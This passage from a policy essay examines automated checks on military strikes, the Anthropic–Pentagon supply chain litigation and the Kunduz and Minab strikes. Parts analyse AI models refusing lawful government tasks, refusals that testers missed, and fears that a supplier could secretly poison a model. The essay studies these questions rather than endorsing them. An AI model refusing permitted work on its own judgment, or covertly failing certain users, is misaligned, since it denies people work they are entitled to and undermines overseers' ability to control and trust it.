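The remit also has to be narrow. A safety inspector may close a reactor because a canal bank is weak, but not because wind power is cheaper. Someone who could block anything for any reason would be governing, even without the power to order anything. An instruction to withhold fire at a displayed red cross is narrow enough for a weapons check, but an instruction to withhold fire when the strike seems unwise would give the check the commander's job.

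People whose decisions may be blocked need to know the rules beforehand so they can plan for them. Ordinary regulators publish their rules, but armed forces cannot always do so because enemies could exploit the details. The commanders who use the weapon and the legislators who oversee them can still know the rules, even if the public sees only an outline.

Someone other than the blocker must be able to review the decision to block. Judges give reasons, and higher courts can reverse their rulings. Software can record what it detected and which rule it applied, but the record is useful only if someone with the power to change the rule reads it. Kennedy kept this kind of oversight of his locks. Seventeen months after ordering them, he approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary that included the procedures for the locks (Kennedy, 1963).

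The last condition is an override, which must work faster for weapons than for courts. Legislators who dislike a court's reading of a statute can amend the statute, but overturning a constitutional ruling may take decades. Most people tolerate that delay because few court rulings cause deaths within the hour. Wrongly blocking a weapons decision can cause deaths that quickly, so an appeal that takes a month would come too late.

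| Check | Who ordered it | What it blocks | Do the forces using it know the rule? | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | The President, with money from Congress | Arming without a code | Yes | The President, by releasing the code |
| No-strike list | A combatant command, under Pentagon rules | Strikes on listed places | Yes, if they have the current list | A commander with that authority |
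| Altered HIMARS launcher | Reportedly the Pentagon | Long-range missiles | Perhaps not, since the change was reportedly secret | Washington, but not Kyiv |
| Trained refusal that testers missed | Nobody in government | Nobody can say in advance | No | The supplier, by training a new model |

### A veto with an override is a demand for a second decision

Suppose software blocks the strike on the workshop because it has detected children in the yard. The software makes the final decision only if nobody can override the block. If a named officer can, that officer reads the reason, looks at the yard again, and either cancels the strike or orders it to proceed and signs for it. The block then requires a second human decision, which delays the commander and rules out a later claim that there was no warning.

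The check's effect depends on who that officer is. If the person who ordered the strike can also override the block, the check will catch mistakes but won't stop someone determined to go ahead. If only a superior can override it, the decision goes up the chain of command, as already happens when the expected harm to civilians exceeds a region's limit. An employee of the supplier would be a bad choice for the same reasons that the proposed telephone calls to Anthropic were objectionable. The armed forces already require two people to agree on some decisions. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must each judge whether a launch order is genuine, though not whether it is wise, and neither can turn all the keys alone.

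Whoever orders the check must also decide what happens if nobody answers, and the right default may differ between planned attacks and self-defence. In the last three seconds of a missile's flight there is no time to ask anyone, so any override at that point has to be a setting that an officer chose before launch.

Overriding can become a habit. If officers override ninety-nine blocks in a hundred, they will stop reading the reasons, and may then override the one block that would have kept children from being killed. A high override rate could mean that the software blocks too readily or that the officers are too hasty. Reviewers would have to look at the individual cases to tell which.

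### A committee that can say no

Sahoo and colleagues want to give blocking power to committees, mostly in universities and funding agencies. Their veto would apply to the transfer and deployment of AI research, so it would act years before any particular strike. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments produce plenty of knowledge about military harm but give nobody the authority to prevent it. They put the argument in a formula:

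(K ∧ ¬A) ⇒ M and (K ∧ V ∧ R) ⇒ ¬M ⇒ P(M | V) ≪ P(M | ¬V)

On this view, ethical knowledge without the authority to refuse a use leads to militarization or abusive deployment. Ethical knowledge combined with a legally protected veto prevents this when a credible risk has been identified. Militarization or abusive deployment is therefore much less likely with a veto than without one.

The conclusion does not follow, because the second statement covers only cases in which someone identifies a risk. Suppose that armed forces would take up 100 research projects if nobody had a veto, and that a committee spots a credible risk in 30 of them. Even if every veto works, 70 projects still go ahead, which is not dramatically fewer than 100. The formula also assumes that a committee will act on any risk it sees, and that the military cannot get the same technology elsewhere. When Google left Project Maven,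 other contractors took over.

A small model in the paper's appendix has a similar weakness. It divides responsibility among everyone in a chain and multiplies the result by the chance that they coordinate. The default values are six actors and a 95 percent chance of coordination for each actor after the first, which makes about 13 percent of the responsibility enforceable. The model simply assumes that a veto raises this figure to 100 percent, so it cannot be evidence for vetoes.

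The definition of *M* matters most for weapons. It combines "militarization" with "abusive deployment", so a veto that kept an air defence system from a country under attack would count as a success, and the formula has no term for a false block.

Sahoo and colleagues' practical design is more careful than their formula. It would limit the veto to categories fixed in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In their sample charter, a veto needs five votes from a committee of eight, which must decide within 30 days and publish its reasons. Appeals go to a separate board, and the committee reviews each veto every year. These rules meet several of the conditions that make courts and inspectors acceptable. The design is less consistent about scope. The veto is not supposed to affect publication, but the paper also suggests delaying publication while someone assesses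 the risk.

The larger gap is the lack of a founding law. Sahoo and colleagues stress that their plan requires no new governmental authority, but their three precedents all depend on governments. Research boards operate under federal rules, and the executive itself imposes export controls. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work under treaties and cannot impose sanctions. Sahoo and colleagues call the consequences of a violation automatic, but the UN Security Council has to vote on sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can block them. Of the proposed routes, conditions on public research grants come closest to a state-ordered check, since elected legislators fund the agencies and could require the committees. A university that wrote a veto into its licences on its own initiative would, like Anthropic, lack democratic authority for it.

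Sahoo and colleagues answer the charge that the committees would be undemocratic by arguing that the communities most exposed to military AI should lead them and hold binding votes. This is a serious challenge to the middle position, because people who are bombed usually have no vote in the country bombing them. A check can therefore have full democratic authority and still give no say to the people it might save. But if those people had a veto, it would be hard to settle who speaks for a town that an armed group controls, and whether the group would choose the delegates. States have mostly protected foreign civilians by binding themselves through the law of war, which is weaker protection than a vote but doesn't depend on picking the right representative.

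### Orders written as code

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) starts from the chain of command. It proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which uses a registry to tie every AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. The architecture's central part is a program called a legal interlock, which checks each act against written rules before the agent acts and "holds no authority of its own".

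For a military system, planners would write the mission order in the normal format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply. A legal officer would review the rules, and a commander's approval would bring them into force. A program applying the rules could then allow an act, deny it or refer it to a named commander. If the commander approves, the system may do only what the request described. For some kinds of attack, several officers would each have a separate program, and the weapon could fire only if the required number of programs allowed it. A drone that lost contact would keep its authority only within the area, period and types of target that the commander had set. Chips in vehicles and weapons would enforce the rules.

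The design does well on remit and override, and it records each verdict for later review. It does less well on published rules. The registry would be searchable, but it would not name the responsible person, and other organisations would not see the internal rules. Rules of engagement are normally secret, so this secrecy may be tolerable if legislators can inspect the rules. The founding law is unfinished, and Blycha and colleagues' open questions include the design's basis in legislation and how to test whether it works. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

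In its basic form, the system makes a machine follow its commander's orders. It would stop a drone from leaving its assigned area, but it would not stop a commander from drawing that area around a village. The rules can also include a clause that applies current statutes and court decisions to each act, and a legislature could make this clause compulsory for weapons. Without that requirement, the commander whose orders most need checking may also write the rules that check them.

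### When the government removes the check

The main objection to state-ordered checks is that a government can remove them when they matter most. A President who wants the armed forces to commit a crime can first order the software switched off. Wiesner saw an advantage in letting one decision release the codes. Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, without asking Congress. A supplier's refusal might remain in force under such a President, because the President did not impose it.

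One reply is that officials who order a check against errors have little reason to remove it, because most governments don't want to bomb hospitals by mistake. This applies when an ambulance pulls up outside a targeted workshop, but not in a coup, where the people ordering the attack intend the harm.

A statute requiring the check can also make its removal difficult and visible. A President would have to persuade Congress to repeal the statute or openly break it, and the technicians ordered to remove the check could refuse or tell someone. Neglect is harder to detect. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command once set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could not delay a launch. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, replied that Blair had confused permissive action links with other systems for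 controlling the use of weapons. Even on Bellovin's account, the story shows why someone outside the force that uses a lock should inspect it.

Lawmakers could go further and divide the power to remove the check, for example by requiring the agreement of a second official outside the President's control. But the harder a check is to switch off, the closer it comes to a veto over the elected commander-in-chief. A US President would probably challenge such a law as an intrusion on the power to command.

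A supplier's check is not clearly safer than one the state orders. Executives can drop it under pressure, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions. A government planning a crime would also look for a model that obeys. The supplier's refusal would help mainly if the government didn't expect it, so the supplier would have to hide it from commanders and voters too. Soldiers and officials who can still refuse offer better protection than either kind of software against a leader who controls the legislature and can choose among suppliers.

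## Is a built-in refusal a power over military decisions? What two courts held

Hegseth called Anthropic's limits a "veto power" over military operations, while Anthropic called them terms of sale. Two federal courts ruled on something close to this disagreement in 2026, because the Pentagon had made the alleged veto part of its legal case for excluding the company. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

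Neither ruling cancels the other. Hegseth had used two statutes, and each court judged his use of one of them.

### Two laws against sabotage

Four days after his post of 27 February, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Anthropic learned of this by email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

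The older of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalized technology industry was exposing the Pentagon's networks to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, including those that run intelligence, command and weapons. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads a similar power. The legal blog Notice & Comment calls it rarely used. Challenges to an exclusion under section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day.

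The two definitions of supply chain risk look alike, but the differences mattered.

| | Section 3252 (Lin's case) | Section 4713 (the D.C. Circuit's case) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
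| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |

A foreign spy who hides a back door in a router fits both definitions. A domestic supplier that openly states what its product will not do is hard to call an adversary, but it is certainly a person, and in some sense it may be manipulating the product. Under section 4713, a great deal therefore depends on how broad the word "manipulate" is.

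Under either statute, the Secretary must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### What the Pentagon alleged

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic's terms restricted operations more than the law did, and that the company was trying to grant itself "an operational veto". He thought this was enough to meet the definition in section 3252. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He called the model a black box in the hands of a hostile party, and said it could degrade as Anthropic fed it new data.

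The rest of the memorandum was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael complained that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, grown hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. By his account, a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into an unacceptable threat within a few months.

A contract term and an off switch would give a supplier very different powers, though Michael treated them as two forms of the same threat. With an off switch, someone at Anthropic could stop a particular strike while it was under way, which would plainly be power over a military decision. A contract term lets the company complain afterwards.

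### The missing off switch

Anthropic told Lin that it had no such switch, and the Pentagon offered no evidence that it did. The company could not access Claude Gov after delivery, the model's monitor only recorded scores, and the disputed limits existed only in the contract.

The undisputed facts in Lin's order also resolve the worry that the model would degrade. A delivered model is static, so its behaviour does not change as new data arrives. When Anthropic supplies a replacement, the testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. The Pentagon then decides whether to install it. Anthropic answers questions about these tests but does not run or supervise them. The Pentagon had also audited the Anthropic software already on its systems, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any tampering.

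The government's case changed as this evidence came in. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In the summer, government lawyers told Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

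The record gave little support to the complaint that Anthropic had questioned an operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on it to a software vendor, but nothing showed whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or its morality. Anthropic did nothing to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before Hegseth acted that the company didn't object to that use.

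### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Sabotage depends on the victim not knowing about it, but Anthropic had spent months telling the Pentagon which uses it objected to. A 2010 Senate report supported her reading, since the senators who wrote it were worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. She also said that if the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too difficult to trust, the statute would put no real limit on him.

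Thayer objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool. That uncertainty is real, but it does not make the vendor an adversary, which section 3252 requires.

The government's own account of the designation makes the fear of sabotage harder to believe. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, according to what the Justice Department told Lin, a defence contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that separately, but the designation did not. Yet a company bent on sabotage could do at least as much damage by hiding a flaw in a weapon's code as by training its model to refuse a request.

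Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He stated that no milder measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any, including the obvious one, which was to stop buying Claude. His six identical letters to congressional committees didn't mention milder measures either. The rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

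Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael produced the reasons for it the following Monday. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Later in the spring, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Lin could not reconcile this with a real belief that the company might poison its software.

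In her view, the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking in public. The usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason to distrust it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

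This part of her reasoning leaves out another change, Hegseth's January order that every AI contract include an any-lawful-use clause. Under that order, limits that the Pentagon had tolerated for two years now broke its policy. That could explain why the Pentagon wanted to part with Anthropic, but not why Hegseth also ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The Pentagon conceded in court that no statute allowed him to give the second order.

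Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to reply before the measures took effect. Given that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the memorandum's mistakes about how Claude works. She held that several agencies had also acted without legal authority when they cut Anthropic off on the President's instructions.

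The government won on one claim, Anthropic's argument that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had mentioned a few procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his powers. She also ruled for agencies that had taken no part in the ban or had taken only interim steps. She blocked the agencies from carrying out this order because it was retaliation, but she did not rule that a President can never give one like it. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

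### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of interfering with military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg Government reported that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's distrust of its supplier were enough to justify the label.

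Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Lin had concentrated on the contract, but Katsas gave more weight to training. He noted that Anthropic had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company also trains the model to follow its constitution, whose principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Katsas wrote that Anthropic admitted it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. Those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. He added that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

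The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover restrictions that a supplier builds in openly. Frazier (2026) points out in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling. In everyday English, "manipulate" can mean to control how something works, without trickery, and a company that trains a model to decline a task has controlled how the model works.

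The majority also held that good motives do not matter. The statute's wording gives this some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate". Section 4713 also covers "any person", whereas section 3252 requires an adversary. In practice, the motive of the engineer who trained the refusal makes no difference to a commander whose drone will not fire.

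The rest of the list supports a narrower reading. Judges often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the specific items before it. Sabotage, adding malicious functions and extracting data are all things a hostile party does to a customer, so "otherwise manipulate" could mean other hostile acts of the same kind. If the phrase covers every deliberate choice about what a product will do, it also covers an ordinary spending limit on a government credit card system. Officials would be very unlikely to call such a limit a threat to national security, but the broad reading leaves that decision to them.

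Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, and the majority replied that the company's training shapes each new version of Claude. The majority is right, and Lin's ruling plays down this kind of power. A supplier that cannot change a model already in use can still decide what a later version will refuse. Lin had answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and chooses when to install it. The department can therefore keep the old model in principle, but an old model soon falls behind what rival states are using, and tests can miss a refusal in a new one.

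### Where the majority's argument is strong and where it strains

The majority's argument is strongest when applied to Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance. Lin called that limit purely contractual, which was true in the sense that Anthropic had no tool for enforcing the contract. But the company also trained Claude to respect privacy, so Claude might decline a lawful surveillance task even if the Pentagon had removed the limit from the contract. The Pentagon therefore had reason to ask whether the values in Anthropic's constitution would have the same effect as the removed clause.

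There is little evidence that Claude had refused requests in military use. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Claude Gov was trained differently. Outside the dispute over usage limits, Anthropic had heard only praise for Claude from its government customers.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also has a logical problem. If the danger lies in Claude's trained refusals, a new contract would not have removed it, because Claude would have behaved the same way after Amodei signed. The government more or less admitted this when it told Lin that Anthropic could alter a future model whatever the contract said. If the danger lies in the contract, it is hard to see what product anyone was manipulating, because a clause does not change the software. Other companies also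 train their models to refuse some requests, so trained refusals alone do not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

The majority's best reply is that the contract was evidence about future training. A company that insists on a limit in negotiations has a motive to train it into the next model, and the Pentagon can reasonably plan for that. Anthropic's lawyers had pointed out that a saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet. But an honest company could also train the limit in, announce it, and leave commanders with the same gap.

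The court did not have to settle how likely this was, because Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, which is easier for the government to show than that the risk was serious. According to the Clearinghouse, the majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", since weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of his job. Lin had also accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but she found nothing to support a suspicion of sabotage, which the majority's reading of section 4713 did not require.

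### The same Constitution, two answers

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the differences between the statutes do not explain that disagreement. On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had found that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the measures she was reviewing.

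The two courts differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin was judging the President's order and Hegseth's post, which attacked a "woke" company and its ideology, and a ban on doing business with the company that went far beyond any need to replace a supplier. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. It is easier to believe that a contract dispute caused the exclusion than that it caused everything Hegseth and Trump announced on 27 February.

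The majority found that the Pentagon had met due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 normally requires notice beforehand, but an agency can delay it for an urgent national security reason. Lin had seen no urgency. She cited the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August, which held that the government should have heard from the Chinese company Hesai before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no principled difference between that label and the one Hegseth gave Anthropic.

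### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge on the panel, disagreed with her colleagues about the reach of the statute and would have ruled for Anthropic. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the case, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is almost certainly missing the word "not".

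Henderson's view was no surprise after the May hearing, where both sides faced hard questions but she described the Pentagon's actions as a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). If the definition does not cover an openly stated refusal, the court need not decide how much deference Hegseth deserves, because Congress gave him no power to act. He could still have declined to renew Anthropic's contract, but he could not have used this act to keep Claude out of other companies' work for the Pentagon.

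### What the rulings mean for each kind of limit

A usage policy is safest under Lin's ruling. A supplier that states its terms openly does not become an adversary by insisting on them, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier can still propose such terms, but the Pentagon may exclude it if the Pentagon considers the opposite term essential, at least where there are also restrictions inside the product to point to. The exclusion can extend to subcontracts, so the supplier may lose much more than the value of the contract under negotiation. Anthropic estimated that all the measures at issue in Lin's case would together reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

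Lin's reasoning makes secrecy the main test for trained refusals. If Anthropic secretly trained Claude to fail whenever someone planned a strike in a certain country, that would be close to what Congress had in mind in 2010. A refusal that the company discloses, or that testers can readily find, would not be. The refusals at the health agency fell between these cases, since nobody had planned to obstruct the agency's work and Lin saw nothing to suggest malice or even negligence.

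Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, disclosing a restriction does not protect a supplier, and Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude became evidence against it. The ruling thus gives suppliers a reason to publish less about their training, although commanders need to know before a strike what a model will refuse. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and adds to contractors' uncertainty. CCIA had backed Anthropic in court and its members have money at stake, but its warning follows from the majority's definition, since every model that declines to help with nerve gas contains a restriction that its maker chose.

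Neither case involved a runtime safeguard that could block anything, because the one on Claude Gov only recorded scores. A safeguard that the supplier operated and could tighten during a war would resemble the off switch that Michael feared. The D.C. Circuit would presumably count it as a risk. Lin might not, if the supplier had disclosed it and the Pentagon had agreed to it. If the Pentagon ran the safeguard and controlled its settings, the supplier would have no control over it, and the dispute would hardly arise under either statute.

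In the workshop example, the D.C. Circuit's ruling would let officials exclude a drone's steering model before the strike if they feared it might refuse, but the ruling would not give the commander any way to override a refusal on the night of the strike.

### Legality without legitimacy

The majority was right that a supplier who trains a model decides some of what its users can do with it, and that this can affect a battle, but Lin was also right that Anthropic could not make decisions about any particular operation. A refusal trained in advance limits the commander's options, much as a rifle's range does, and becomes a veto only if the commander has no other way to act. Both courts assumed that the Pentagon could find another way by changing suppliers.

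Neither court had to decide whether the refusal itself was legitimate, because the question before them was what the government may do to a supplier. The D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to keep out a model trained to decline a task, but it did not hold that a company needs permission from voters or officials before training one. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for arguing in public about the limits on military AI, which is different from giving the company a right to set those limits. Neither court ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, and neither had to rule on Hegseth's threat to compel retraining under the Defense Production Act.

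The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives accountable officials one kind of control. Under the majority's reading, a statute passed by Congress lets a Secretary remove a refusal that no official asked for. But the statute doesn't list acceptable refusals. A Secretary could exclude one supplier's model and keep a rival's that declines the same request, and a court that requires only ample support might let both decisions stand. That is democratic authority in the limited sense that an official whom the President can dismiss made the choice, but voters would still have trouble finding out what it was. Neither court compared the wrongful strikes a refusal might prevent with the false blocks it might cause.

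### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit would reconsider the case instead of a panel of three. Frazier thinks the record of what members of Congress said and wrote about the 2018 act points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority drew from dictionary definitions. Such records do not bind judges, but he notes that Supreme Court justices with different judicial philosophies have recently been willing to look beyond a statute's text.

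The full court had not announced a decision by late November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts turn down most requests to take a case.

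The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, even though Lin has set aside the designation under section 3252. The government had appealed Lin's temporary order from March, but both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the D.C. Circuit. If the full court limits "manipulate" to covert or hostile acts, the Pentagon could still stop buying a model whose refusals it dislikes, but it could not use the 2018 act to bar its contractors from supplying that model.

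## Do automated checks prevent more harm than they cause?

Whether a check does more good than harm depends on the share of requested strikes that are wrongful, the share of wrongful strikes the check stops, the share of lawful strikes it blocks by mistake, and how much worse a wrongful strike is than a false block. Armed forces rarely publish the first three figures, and nobody can measure the last.

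### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Commanders make 1,000 strike requests, of which 20 (2 percent) are wrongful. An automated check blocks 70 percent of the wrongful requests and 3 percent of the 980 lawful ones, so it stops 14 wrongful strikes and about 29 lawful ones. The check causes more harm than it prevents unless a wrongful strike is more than 2.1 times as bad as a blocked lawful one (29.4 / 14 = 2.1).

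More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are wrongful, *s* the share of those that the check stops, *f* the share of lawful requests that it blocks, and *w* how many times worse a wrongful strike is than a false block. The check pays if

*w* > *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*)

Now suppose that only 0.2 percent of requests are wrongful. The same software catches 1.4 wrongful strikes on average and still blocks about 30 lawful ones, so a wrongful strike has to be about 21 times as bad as a blocked lawful one for the software to prevent more harm than it causes. The software is as accurate as before, but there are fewer wrongful strikes to catch. About one block in 22 is correct, compared with about one in three in the first case. To return the ratio to 2.1, engineers would have to cut the rate of false blocks from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent.

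The share of wrongful requests is hard to establish, even after a war. In 2017 the reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published *The Uncounted*, an investigation of the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq. The American-led coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one of every 157 strikes. Khan and Gopal visited the sites of 103 strikes and found civilian deaths in one of every five. A strike that kills civilians can be lawful, so neither figure is a rate of wrongful strikes. But if every such strike counted as wrongful, the example's check would need a ratio of 6.7 using the coalition's figure and 0.17 using the reporters'. People who agree about how well the software works could therefore disagree about whether to install it, because they accept different estimates of how many strikes are wrongful.

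They would also have to agree on *w*. If a wrongful strike kills a school full of children and a false block leaves an ammunition depot standing for another day, 21 is far too low. If a wrongful strike would have killed one bystander and a false block lets a car bomb kill nine soldiers, even 2.1 may be too high. The right value of *w* depends on how much risk soldiers should accept to spare foreign civilians, which testing the software cannot determine.

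Someone still has to choose that ratio, so the question of authority remains. But the calculation gives an accountable official a specific ratio to set, and the official could reasonably set one for planned attacks and another for self-defence.

### Kunduz: a match that nobody made

At about two in the morning on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship opened fire on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The crew had meant to attack a government building about 400 metres away that Afghan forces believed the Taliban had taken. They fired 211 rounds at the hospital in about half an hour, killing at least 42 people.

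US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and that their data link then failed. They moved away from the target after what they took for a missile launch, so when they entered the correct coordinates, their sensors pointed at an open field. They searched nearby for a building that matched the description they had heard by radio, and settled on the hospital.

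About a minute before firing, the gunship's crew gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. Médecins Sans Frontières reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes into the attack. Headquarters staff took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

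This is the best case for an automated check. A program at Bagram would only have had to measure the distance between two points on a map. It would seldom block a lawful strike, because it would react only near listed places. The list also already had the commanders' authority. But because the data link was down, somebody would still have had to type in the coordinates within that minute, and a warning would have had to reach the crew before they fired.

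Checking a target's coordinates against a list does not help when the list is wrong. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. TRT World quotes George Tenet, then CIA director, telling Congress that maintaining databases was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and had suffered because staff were overstretched.

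### Minab: warnings that commanders bypassed

On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That morning, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

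Within two weeks, Pentagon investigators reached a preliminary finding that Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, two people briefed on the finding told CNN (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The school had once shared a compound with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

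Other claims about the cause come from anonymous officials. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. If these sources are right, the Pentagon's automated check worked, but it could only warn commanders and could not block their decisions.

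Officials disagree about AI's role. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to identify the most important targets. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from officials involved in the unpublished review. They said staff fed the Minab site into Maven, which recommended it as a first-day target. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

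In March, Albergotti (2026) had reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human analysts missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Maven uses language models such as Claude to summarize documents, but none of these accounts traces the mistake to Claude. The two versions also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because people left a false entry in a database and others may then have trusted software to notice it.

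In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". According to Crust News, the State Department dismissed the findings as not credible. The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and no court has tried the case.

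Several possible checks would have let this strike through. A comparison with the no-strike list would have found nothing if the school was on file as part of a military base. A language model reading the same file would have had no basis for flagging this target in particular. A seeker of the kind Galliott and Scholz propose could have stopped the strike only by recognizing a playground rather than a red cross.

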